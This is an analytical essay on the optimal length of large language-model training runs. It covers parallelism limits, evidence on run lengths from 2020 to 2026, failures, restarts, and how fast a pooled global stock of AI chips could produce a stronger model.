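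No published model seems to combine the two limits. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023), a post that tests the waiting model against past runs, comes close. It lists unlimited parallelism among the model's false assumptions, though as a less important one than others, and notes that limited parallelism is part of why a developer cannot simply rent an enormous number of chips just before the deadline. But it does not calculate how limited parallelism changes the best length. Putting the limits from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph into the waiting model gives an answer, although neither team published it and no large run has tested it.

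### A general rule

Suppose that the computation a run can perform grows as its length L to the power p. Suppose also that the improvements a developer can get only by starting later grow at a combined rate g. With a fixed deadline,

effective compute ∝ L^p × exp(−g × L)

The slope of this expression is zero when p/L = g, so the best length is

L = p/g

If a developer has a fixed stock of chips and can keep them all busy, doubling the training time doubles the computation, so p is 1 and the rule reduces to 1/g, as in the waiting model. At the limits set by data movement, doubling the time allows four times the computation, so p is 2.

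The limits also change what g should include. Ordinarily, g has to include hardware progress as well as algorithmic progress, because cheaper chips let a developer train faster on the same budget. At the latency wall, the run can't use more chips, so neither a bigger budget nor lower chip prices would speed it up. New hardware is worth waiting for only if it shortens the delays or raises the ceiling in some other way.

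With algorithms improving 3x a year, the best length at the latency wall is

2/ln 3 = 1.82 years

or about 22 months, compared with 8.6 months in the ordinary case.

Most of the difference comes from p. Leaving out hardware progress lengthens the best run only from 8.6 months to 10.9, and doubling p then doubles it to about 22 months.

### What a short run loses

A run that misses the best length gets the following share of the best attainable effective compute, where x is its length divided by the best length:

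share = (x × exp(1 − x))^p

| Run length | Ordinary case, algorithms at 3x a year | Latency wall, 3x a year | Latency wall, 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | 1% | 6% |
| 3 months | 67% | 11% | 34% |
| 6 months | 94% | 32% | 77% |
| 8.6 months | 100% | 52% | 97% |
| 12 months | 94% | 74% | 98% |
| 22 months | 54% | 100% | 49% |
| 36 months | 17% | 74% | 9% |

At the latency wall, if algorithms improve 3x a year, a 22-month run performs 53 times as much computation as a 3-month run that ends on the same day. Its algorithms are 19 months older, which cuts that advantage by a factor of 5.6, so it finishes with more than nine times the effective compute. A developer who kept to 3-month runs would reach the same level two years later. In the ordinary case, the delay would be only 3.4 months.

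If algorithms improve 10x a year, the best length is 4.6 months in the ordinary case and 10.4 months at the wall. Long runs go out of date sooner, so short ones lose less. (Retraining time can also slow down software progress itself, an effect that *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates.)

The developer has to plan the extra length from the beginning. A run planned for twice the time can train a model twice as large on twice as much text, which uses four times the computation. Extending a run already under way only trains the same model on more text, so doubling the time just doubles the computation.

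### Between the ordinary case and the wall

Few developers would go straight from one case to the other, because extra chips still make a run faster past the utilization limit, though each one speeds it up by less.

Suppose a developer has n chips and the run could use m of them efficiently, with m smaller than n. If utilization falls in proportion to (m/n)^a, then

computation ∝ L × n × (m/n)^a

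The efficient number m grows with the size of the model, and so with the square root of computation. Substituting that and solving for computation gives

computation ∝ L^p × n^(2 − p), where p = 2/(2 − a)

When a is 0, extra chips lose nothing and p is 1. When a is 1, they add no speed and p is 2. Because the number of chips now counts only to the power 2 − p, so does the fall in their price. If algorithms improve at rate s and hardware at rate h, the best length becomes

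L = p/(s + (2 − p) × h)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect a to be about a third or a quarter between the two limits. The table uses a third.

| Situation | p | Best length, algorithms at 3x a year | Best length, 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips work efficiently | 1 | 8.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Past the utilization limit | 1.2 | 10.8 months | 5.7 months |
| At the latency wall | 2 | 22 months | 10.4 months |

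Passing the utilization limit therefore changes the best length by only about two months. This estimate assumes that hardware progress makes the same kind of chip cheaper. If chips instead gained faster arithmetic without faster memory or networking, fewer of them could work efficiently.

The best length probably does most of its rising, from 11 months to 22, when a run's computation is close to the wall. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, latency alone starts to reduce utilization when a run uses about a ninth of the computation at the wall. Below that point, the main problem is bandwidth, which developers can buy more of.

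The largest known runs are still below the utilization limit, so the 8.6-month figure applies to them. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the best length would rise to between 10 and 11 months from around 2028. Epoch AI suggests that once runs reach their best length, developers could keep computation growing by using more chips. Adding chips is effective below the utilization limit, less effective above it, and ineffective at the wall.

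A 22-month run at the wall would use about 10³³ FLOP and train on about 60 quadrillion tokens, assuming batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually do. That is over 5,000 times as much computation as Epoch AI expects power and chip supplies to allow by 2030. A run that long could become relevant only if the wall were far lower than the formulas suggest.

### How the assumptions affect the result

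The 22-month figure depends on several assumptions about how runs grow and what a developer can change later. The next table shows the best length once extra chips stop helping if only one of those assumptions is wrong, assuming algorithms improve 3x a year.

| Assumption | Alternative | Best length at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size and depth grow at the same rate | Batch size stays fixed while depth grows | 17 months |
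| Batch size and depth grow at the same rate | Batch size grows as the square root of tokens, and depth more slowly | 28 months |
| Parameters and tokens grow in proportion | The developer fixes the model's size in advance | 11 months |
| The recipe is fixed at the start | The developer can add half of all algorithmic progress near the end | 44 months |
| Delays do not improve | Delays fall tenfold over ten years | 15 months |

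The square-root alternative is close to what Bergsma and colleagues found when they fitted the critical batch size to all their measurements. DeepSeek's law is steeper still and would make the best length about three years.

The Chinchilla rule affects the best length only by making parameters and tokens grow together. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has no effect, because a different ratio would change the limit by the same factor for runs of every length. A shortage of fresh text would reduce the best length, because repeated text adds less and less, which would shrink the benefit of a longer run.

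The assumption that the recipe stays fixed during a run is also doubtful. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a reader commenting on Sevilla and colleagues' article points out that they can resume training from a saved copy even after changing the learning method. Improvements added this way do not belong in g, and including them makes the calculated length too short. Changing the size or design of a half-trained model is harder, and the square law depends on choosing the right size at the start.

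A firm deadline favors a shorter run. Developers also want to release models early, and the post on past runs argues that anyone who values speed would choose a run shorter than the waiting model's optimum. The same reasoning applies at the point where extra chips stop helping, because a developer there would have to wait nearly two years for any result.

### Whether better algorithms raise the ceiling

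The most questionable part of the calculation is how it counts algorithmic progress. Gundlach points out that much of the research measures how many operations a new method saves, even though a method can shorten training without saving any. At the latency wall, a run can still perform more operations by using a wider model on more chips, without lengthening its steps, but it cannot fit in more steps.

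An improvement therefore helps at the wall only if it reduces the number of steps needed for a given result. If it does, it helps twice, because a run that learns more from each step can also make good use of a larger model. The best length is then

L = 1/r

where r is the rate at which the necessary number of steps falls.

Suppose progress of 3x a year comes equally from needing fewer tokens and needing fewer parameters. The number of steps needed then falls by a factor of √3, or 1.73, each year, so the best length is 1/ln 1.73 years, which is again 22 months. It would be 10.9 months if all the progress came from needing fewer tokens. If all the progress came from needing fewer parameters, a developer who could no longer speed up training by adding chips would have no reason to wait for it.

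Nobody has measured this split directly. In the experiments by Patel and Han, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and better model designs for the rest. If better data saved only tokens and better designs saved only parameters, the best length would be about 17 months. That assumption is crude, since a better design can also help a model learn faster from each token, but it suggests that 22 months may be somewhat too long.

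Algorithms could also raise the critical batch size, which would let each step process more tokens. The growth rate of the batch size adds to r. If better algorithms doubled the useful batch size every year, the best run length once extra chips stop helping would fall to 9.7 months. Reaching 8.6 months would require the useful batch size to grow about 2.3-fold a year.

*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such a gain might be. It reports tests of the Gauss-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope to choose each update, on models of 45 million and 150 million parameters. With batches so large that increasing them further saved no steps, the method reached a target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimizer. Its critical batch size was also well above that of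 earlier methods.

A 5.4-fold cut in steps would raise the latency wall about 29-fold if each step took no longer. But each step in the experiment took much longer, because Abreu and colleagues calculated each update by running a series of sequential Muon steps on a simplified version of the model. The 54 updates therefore contained many more than 54 sequential steps, and the method as they built it would not shorten a run. They present it as a target for methods that need less computation, not as a practical optimizer.

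Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that curvature-based methods will ever be practical for the largest runs, because calculating the full curvature is normally impossible and estimating it can make training unstable. They accept that critical batch sizes could rise greatly if someone solved these problems. Even then, larger batches couldn't replace every training step. Theoretical bounds that Schaipp cites include an error term that shrinks only with more steps, whatever the batch size.

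Versions that take less compute show some promise. Abreu and colleagues also tried a method that ignores how curvature in one layer depends on the others, and it needed only 78 steps. If a practical optimizer achieved the full 5.4-fold reduction in steps without making each step longer, a developer who can no longer speed up training by adding chips and has 22 months until the deadline could wait almost 18 months for it. The developer would still finish with a better model than by starting at once with the old optimizer.

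## How long runs last in practice, and why

At 2025 growth rates, the best length for a run below the utilization limit is 8.6 months. Training runs have been getting longer for years, but most runs whose length is known are still much shorter than that.

### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Training time grew about 1.4x a year (90% interval: 1.3x to 1.5x). At that rate it would reach the optimum around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029 because both the trend and the optimum are uncertain.

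The date also depends on which models the trend includes. Jaime Sevilla, who led the work on the waiting model, has given a slower growth rate of about 30% a year for notable models of the past decade. Starting from the 90 days that large runs such as Llama 3's can take, he projects that runs will reach nine months only by the end of the 2020s.

Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but their share since 2020 looks smaller. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training computation has grown 4.8x a year since 2020. Lengthening runs by 1.4x a year accounts for just over a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The analysis also estimates that if run length had stayed fixed, the computation supplied by the same clusters would have grown 3.2x a year. If runs stop getting longer, growth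 would therefore fall to about 3.2x a year, unless developers add chips faster than before.

### Run lengths in 2025 and 2026

Few developers publish how long they trained, so it is hard to check whether the trend has held. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared the documentation of 41 model releases with a fixed list of disclosure requirements, and only two releases met the requirement for development time. Some of the others gave GPU-hours or compute budgets, but without enough detail to meet it. The audit covered only models with downloadable weights, so it left out most of the largest commercial models.

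Microsoft has disclosed more about its training runs than most companies. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the training of MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model, on about 8,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, Chinese reading notes on that report, puts the useful share of the run's time at 90% and the lost time at 51 hours, which implies a run of about 510 hours, or 21 days. The next model, MAI-Base-2, took 38 days on 16,000 GPUs of the same type, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. MAI-Base-2 therefore used about 3.5 times as much chip time as MAI-Base-1, and the increase came almost equally from adding chips and training for longer.

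These were not frontier runs; MAI-Base-1 used less than a fifth of the computation of Llama 3.1 405B, a model two years older. Only statements and estimates are available for the largest runs of 2026. Elon Musk said that pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model at his company xAI takes two months, in a statement discussed by MindStudio. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, puts the usual outside estimate at three to four months.

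| Run | GPUs | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | about 68 days of computing | Calculated from Meta's figures |
| MAI-Base-1, 2026 | about 8,000 GB200s | about 21 days | Calculated from lost time |
| MAI-Base-2, 2026 | 16,000 GB200s | 38 days | Microsoft's announcement |
| xAI's 10-trillion-parameter model | – | about 2 months | Musk's statement |
| Largest runs of 2026 | – | 3 to 4 months | Outside estimates |

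One of Epoch AI's two analyses projects that runs will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, and the other projects that they will reach a year in March 2029. If run length grows 1.4x a year, those projections imply that the largest runs of late 2026 should have lasted between five and a half and seven and a half months. The public figures are well below that, so run length has probably been growing more slowly or has stopped growing. But the evidence is poor, because Musk was describing a run that had not finished, and outsiders often assume a length of about three months to estimate a run's computation, as the LessWrong calculation for Mythos 5 did.

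### Pretraining and the stages after it

The 2026 lengths in the table cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

The training that follows pretraining can now take as long as pretraining itself. After pretraining MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens, Microsoft trained it on another 3.55 trillion that emphasised science, mathematics and code. It then did three separate reinforcement-learning runs, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined the results in a single model. These runs lasted thousands of steps. Pretraining takes many more steps, but each reinforcement-learning step takes longer because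 the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. *Outcome per dollar becomes the frontier metric* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Microsoft designed its reinforcement-learning system, Rocket, for runs of weeks or months.

Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve a model without more pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

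The waiting model applies mainly to pretraining, because reinforcement learning can begin with the latest methods. But both stages delay the release. A developer who spends three months on each waits six months to release, even though the pretraining recipe is only three months old when pretraining ends.

### A test against 95 past runs

The waiting model assumes that developers weigh a longer run against better chips. The 2023 post that tested the model against past runs found almost no sign of this. Only 95 of the 746 training runs in its initial data had enough information for the test, and most of the others had no recorded length.

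The longest of the 95 runs took 4,320 hours, or six months, in 2019. That exceeds only the shortest of the model's limits, 5.4 months, which accounts for better hardware, rising budgets and algorithms that improve about 2.5x a year. With the slower algorithmic progress in the 2022 article, that limit rises to 6.5 months, which is longer than the six-month run.

The model was worse at describing how developers choose. The average run used a GPU released 2.54 years earlier, which gave about half as much computing speed per dollar as the best available, whereas developers who timed their runs to catch better hardware would mostly use recent chips. The model also implies that longer runs should have started on worse chips than shorter runs in the same year, but the data showed this pattern only in 2016, which had only four runs. The results were much the same for runs of over 100 hours and for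 runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP.

A third test found that longer runs got far more computation per dollar, although developers who had chosen the best length would gain nothing by training for longer. This is limited evidence that they chose badly, because computation per dollar is the length of a run multiplied by the chips' speed per dollar. The lengths differed by several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation was nearly certain. Many of the runs were also far too short for the age of their chips or algorithms to matter.

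The post's team also asked researchers how they chose the length of a run. Many did not answer or could not share the information. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, replied that progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict to plan a run's length around it.

The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the waiting model does not describe past decisions, and with 85% confidence that it will not describe future ones. It still describes the model's limits as plausible. Based on the longest run so far, it offers a rough alternative forecast that runs will stay below about six months until 2030. Extrapolating the longest run of each year gives 6.6 months in 2030.

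Sevilla replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expects a limit of about a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, because developers who train for much longer would fall behind whether or not they calculate the limit.

Both positions can be right, since the post disputes how developers choose run lengths and Sevilla defends a limit on which run lengths succeed. But runs of up to six months do little to confirm a one-year limit, because they would be equally consistent with no limit if developers stop early for commercial reasons. Strong evidence for the limit would require some developers to train for well over a year and then fall behind.

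### New generations, second uses and rented chips

In the waiting model, hardware improves smoothly, but new GPU designs appear only every one to two years. Most runs begin and end within one generation, so a developer who started somewhat later would get the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept this and expect it to change the best run length by a few months at most.

Because chips improve in generations, the decision to start or wait depends on when the next one arrives. If hardware improves 1.35x a year, a generation that arrives after two years is about 1.8 times as good as the last. A developer with 8.6 months until a deadline and no chips yet would get more computation by waiting for the new generation only if it is less than 3.9 months away, because beyond that the better chips can't make up for the lost time. Hardware progress has little effect on the optimal run length in any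 case, since leaving it out of the calculation adds only about two months.

A more serious problem is that the model charges the full price of the chips to one run, although the developer can use them again. Epoch AI looked at how long each commercial AI chip stayed in use for frontier training, defined here as training a model that was among the ten largest when published. The five designs since NVIDIA's V100 that had dropped out of such training did so a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. These figures are slightly too high because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it. Even so, an 8.6-month run takes up less than a fifth of the time a typical chip is used for frontier training.

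Developers also have plenty of other work for their chips, including experiments, generating synthetic data and training models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). In April 2026, xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 site, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*. A shorter run frees the chips for such work sooner, so counting their value after the run favours runs shorter than the model's optimum.

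Renting chips would favour even shorter runs, but the rental market is too small for the largest runs, and building a huge cluster takes time. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days, which observers considered extremely fast. Even that build took about as long as the largest runs of 2026 are thought to last.

### Adding chips and moving to new ones

A developer who can improve a run after it has started gives up less by starting now instead of later.

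Adding more chips of the same kind is the simplest improvement, because the model and the training method stay the same. The batch must be large enough to occupy the new chips, but Merrill and colleagues found that the useful batch size grows early in training, so a later batch can occupy more chips than the first. In 2024, Musk planned to double the new Colossus cluster within months. The gain from such an expansion depends on when the chips arrive. Doubling a cluster halfway through a run raises total computation by half if the new chips work at full efficiency, but doubling it three-quarters of the way through raises it by only a quarter.

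Moving a run to a new type of chip is harder, but developers can save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, and load them on other machines. When Sevilla and colleagues published their article, several readers argued that companies would therefore move half-trained models to new hardware. One thought an existing run could benefit from upgrades nearly as much as a new one, because major hardware changes are slow compared with the length of a run.

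Another reader replied that moving to newer chips always has drawbacks. From the V100 to the A100 and then the H100, memory at least doubled each time, while high-precision arithmetic improved much less and chips gained new number formats. These changes affect the best width, depth, expert size and batch size for a model. A model designed for the old chips may leave much of the new memory empty or need more communication between servers. Switching to less precise numbers can make training unstable unless the developer also changes the model.

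GPT-4 may be an example. Members of EleutherAI told the 2023 team that OpenAI changed hardware midway through training the model and that this lengthened the run. This claim is second-hand, but it suggests that changing hardware can lengthen a run even when the change succeeds.

Readers also proposed enlarging a model during training, by adding layers or by expanding it in every dimension. This would matter most near the limits on parallelism, where the main benefit of a longer run is that it can train a larger model. The reader who raised the idea knew of a method for image models but had found none for language models, so it is unclear whether an enlarged model would match one trained at full size from the start.

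### When to start again

The best-known comparison between upgrading a model and restarting it comes from OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. During training, the team kept changing the network's design, the training settings and the version of the game. At the end, they trained a new agent, called Rerun, using the final setup from the start. Rerun won 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five with only 20% as much training.

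The team could not have made the full fivefold saving at the outset, because it knew the final setup only after the first run. OpenAI said that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the original. Finding a good recipe takes a lot of computation for language models too. Denain and Wu conclude that final training runs account for less than half of what AI companies spend on research computing. The fivefold ratio may not apply to language models, however, because OpenAI Five was a game-playing agent.

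How good does a new recipe have to be before a developer should abandon a run? Suppose that a fraction f of the run is complete and that the new recipe is e times as efficient but works only from the start. By the same deadline, a developer who restarts has a fraction 1 − f of the original computation, worth e times as much as before. Restarting is better if

e × (1 − f) > 1

| Share of the run completed | Efficiency gain that justifies a restart |
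|---|---|
| 25% | more than 1.33 times |
| 50% | more than 2 times |
| 75% | more than 4 times |
| 90% | more than 10 times |

If algorithms improve smoothly at 3x a year, they become only 1.48 times as efficient in the first half of an 8.6-month run, so the developer should continue. In the first half of a two-year run, they become three times as efficient, so the developer should restart. A fivefold improvement like Rerun's would justify restarting a run up to 80% complete.

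Much larger jumps may be possible. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's new recipe needed about 50 times less computation to match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, at predicting unseen text. The reduction ranged from 45 times on research papers to 127 times on mathematics problems. A developer with access to such an improvement should abandon even a run that was 95% complete. However, Magic compared its recipe with another company's, so the figure does not show how much one developer's methods would improve during a run.

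The readers' debate produced a useful rule for less extreme cases. A developer could keep training an old model through many changes to the optimizer or its settings, since each might save only about a third of the computation. A new architecture or a very different kind of chip would justify a fresh start, and the developer would then adopt all the smaller improvements accumulated in the meantime. Steady research progress would then reach users in jumps, each time a developer replaced an old model.

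### Reusing models in 2025 and 2026

Developers reuse pretrained models, mostly by adding later stages of training. Microsoft started all three of its reinforcement-learning runs from MAI-Base-1. OpenAI may have built GPT-4o and o3 on much the same base model, since their pretraining losses are similar, though two different models could also have similar losses.

Further training also lets a developer release a new version quickly. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, and that Musk said Grok 4.7 would follow in three to four weeks after more training on data from SpaceX. The short interval suggests that xAI was extending an existing model.

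These examples show that reuse saves time, but none of them compares a reused model with a new one trained on the same total computation. The reused models also keep their original architecture. A developer can add new data and better reinforcement learning to an old model for a while, but needs a new pretraining run to get the gains that depend on a new architecture.

### Hardware failures

Sevilla and colleagues give hardware failures as one reason to keep runs short. They cite the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta. Its team could rarely train for more than one or two days before something on the 128 servers needed attention. Over two months, staff restarted the run by hand 35 times.

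Better software has since removed much of this burden. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. (Meta's total of 466 includes planned ones.) Software handled about 99% of the interruptions without significant work by staff, on a cluster about 16 times the size of OPT-175B's.

Failures are a stronger argument against large clusters than against long runs. At a constant failure rate per chip, the number of failures is proportional to the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run. A developer who halves the chips and doubles the time has the same number of failures, but each one stops half as many chips, so the run loses half as much chip time.

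The MAI-Base-1 run lost 51 hours despite good engineering. About 18 of those hours came from chips that ran at reduced speed, 14 from periods when training stopped, and 6.5 from repeating work done since the last checkpoint. The total loss was about a tenth of the run, too little to explain why developers would train for three months instead of nine.

### Errors that come to light late

Mistakes are a better reason than chip failures to avoid long runs. A failed chip sets a run back by minutes or hours, but a flaw in the data or the model's design can waste all the training done since it was introduced. The longer the run, the more training can be lost if the flaw is found late.

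Going back to an earlier checkpoint does not always help. When training PaLM, Google found that some batches made the loss jump, although the same data caused no trouble at other points in the run. In experiments with BigGAN, an image generator, going back thousands of steps did not prevent the model from eventually failing. The cause of such a failure may predate every useful checkpoint.

Some faults also appear only at full scale. *From Detection to Recovery* analyses 73 days of logs from a 504-GPU cluster and reports that the storage system became a bottleneck only in real operation. A test of a few hours on a few machines would not have exposed it.

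Developers therefore try to find problems before the main run. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft tested each change on a series of smaller models with 12 to 78 layers, because improvements in small models often fade in larger ones. It accepted a change only after it had worked at several sizes. Such tests reduce the risk of a long run but take time before it starts.

Microsoft used the same series to compare designs by training time as well as computation. To reach the same performance, a design with experts in every layer needed about 3% less computation than one with experts in every second layer, but the latter needed 18% less time. The team picked the faster design, although a comparison by FLOP alone would have favored the other.

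### Pressure to release

Even a run that goes perfectly delays the model's release, and pretraining is only the first part of the wait. According to MindStudio, later stages include further training, alignment work, safety evaluations, making the model cheaper to run, and integrating it into products.

xAI's Grok 5 illustrates the problem. The company had planned to launch it at the end of 2025 but delayed it, according to R&D World. Meanwhile, it kept releasing new versions of Grok 4, and by August 2026 the latest was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely watched index. A developer can thus hide a long run from its customers by updating an older model, but those updates use chips and staff that could have worked on the new one.

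In the waiting model, a developer who trains for three or four months gets 67% to 80% of the best attainable effective compute, and ends up two to three and a half months behind where an optimal run would have put it. Many companies could still reasonably prefer the shorter run, because it commits their chips for less than half as long as the optimal one, lets them correct mistakes in the next run, and gives them several more chances a year to change their plans.

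When progress is faster, a model released late falls further behind. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A six-month delay therefore puts a model about 0.08 behind at the new rate, compared with about 0.01 at the earlier rate.

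The new rate may not last. gw attributes the jump to OpenAI failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applying all the research from that period in one release. Larger runs followed within five or six months, on chips the company already had. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the pressure for shorter runs should ease once it has used up the backlog.

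## How fast a large pool of chips becomes a more capable model

Commercial pressure keeps runs short when many developers compete with similar numbers of chips. This would change if one actor suddenly controlled far more chips than anyone else, as might happen if a government took over the AI chips in its territory or several large companies merged and trained a single model. How soon that actor had a better model would depend on how much of the pooled compute one run could use.

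### Twenty million chips in one run

Epoch AI counts chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, based on their processing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026, and Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million by May. An actor could gather most of these chips from a few owners, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

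At 40% utilization, 20 million H100s would perform 6.24 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. That is about three times the utilization limit of 2 × 10²⁸ for a run of that length. The pool's output grows in proportion to time, while the limit grows with its square. With t in months, the two are equal when

6.24 × 10²⁸ × (t/3) = 2 × 10²⁸ × (t/3)²

which gives t = 9.4 months. A run of that length could use the whole pool at good utilization and would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

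An actor in a hurry could still use all the chips in a shorter run, because utilization falls only gradually past the limit. The calculation of the best run length assumed that, for a model of a given size, utilization falls with the cube root of the number of chips. But a run with more computation trains a larger model, which can use more chips efficiently, so utilization falls only with the fifth root of the excess over the limit. The pool exceeds the limit by a factor of 3.12, which would lower utilization from 40% to 32%. At that rate, the pool would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

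The 9.4-month figure comes from treating the limit as a cap on computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas also give a limit on the number of chips, 2.5 million H100s for a three-month run, but they assume the chips work at nearly full speed. If the constraint is the number of chips, regardless of their speed, a run would have to last two years to use all 20 million efficiently. Even under that constraint, a three-month run on the whole pool would perform about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

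### How uncertain the example is

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their limits accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The table applies the same fifth-root rule to show what different limits would mean for the pool.

| Utilization limit for three months | Shortest run that uses the whole pool well | Computation in 3 months | Computation in 9.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 78 years | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
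| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.8 years | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 9.4 months | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4 weeks | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 3 days | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The shortest efficient run could thus last from a few days to a lifetime, but the computation possible in three months varies only about threefold. The three-month figure is therefore much more useful for judging how dangerous or valuable such a pool would be. It depends on the fifth-root rule, which follows from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rough expectation about utilization, and nobody has tested that expectation on a cluster anywhere near this size. If utilization fell with the cube root of the excess instead, the computation possible in three months would vary almost sevenfold.

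Doubling the number of chips doubles the length of the shortest efficient run and quadruples its computation. A pool of only the five largest owners' chips, 71% of the total, would have to run for 6.6 months and would perform about 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If that pace has continued since May, there are now nearly 40 million H100-equivalents, and a run that used them all efficiently would have to last almost 19 months.

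AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. A training run on that many chips would have to last almost four years to use them all efficiently. In three months, the chips could still perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly as much as 20 million chips could in nine months. The forecast is slightly too high so far, since its growth rate implies 26 million by May 2026, but the actual stock would catch up if it kept tripling every year.

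The calculation is also based on identical H100s, but the real pool would include chips from NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, with different memory, networks and software. In a single run, the fastest chips would have to wait for the slowest at every step, unless engineers gave each type a share of the work that matched its speed. An actor might do better to use only the newest and most uniform part of the pool.

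### Preparing the run and finishing the model

The world's chips are spread over many data centres, so the actor would have to link these sites before training on all of them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation assumes that fast network connections join every server. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP trains a model with 40 trillion parameters, and each step would take about 1.2 seconds at the simulation's batch size. If each site processed part of every batch, it would have to exchange about 80 terabytes of gradients per step (at two bytes per parameter), which would require a connection of over 500 terabits per second.

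Combining changes only every 32 steps, as in Min's experiments with DiLoCo, would cut this to around 17 terabits per second, though those experiments used models thousands of times smaller. Distance is a smaller problem, because a signal crosses 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 20 milliseconds.

Data could take longer to prepare than the network. The same model would train on about 800 trillion tokens, over 50 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Repeating a small collection of text many times would make large batches less useful, and an actor with surplus chips needs large batches to use them all. The pool could instead generate 800 trillion tokens of new text in about two days, even at 5% utilization, because a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Testing whether a model learns anything useful from that text would take much longer.

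That requires test runs, whose duration falls more slowly than their computation. At the utilization limit, a test with 1% of the main run's computation takes a tenth as long as the main run, or about four weeks, however many chips are available. It would also use more computation than any publicly known run of 2026. The actor could run many such tests in parallel, but a second round that depended on the first round's results would take another four weeks.

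At the failure rate Meta recorded, software would also have to handle an interruption about every eight seconds. After pretraining, reinforcement learning could take more weeks or months, as it did for Microsoft. Some of this work can overlap, but six months for everything outside the main run seems a reasonable guess. A three-month run would then produce a finished model after nine months, and a 9.4-month run after a little over fifteen.

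### The pool compared with ordinary growth

Other developers would keep scaling up in the meantime, so the next table assumes that the largest known training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year from about 10²⁷ FLOP. The lead is how many years ahead of that trend the pooled run would be.

| | 3-month run | 9.4-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Computation relative to the largest known runs | 50 times | about 200 times |
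| Growth of ordinary runs during training | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Lead when training ends | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Lead with six months of other work | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The pool gives a large jump in capability whether the run is short or long, but tripling the run's length adds only about four months to the lead. An actor worried about rivals would probably prefer the shorter run.

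Algorithmic progress strengthens the preference for shorter runs. Suppose the actor needs a model 9.4 months from now. Training the whole time gives about four times the computation of training for only the last three months. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the shorter run can use better methods because it starts later, which reduces the longer run's advantage to 2.2 times. At 10x a year, the advantage almost disappears.

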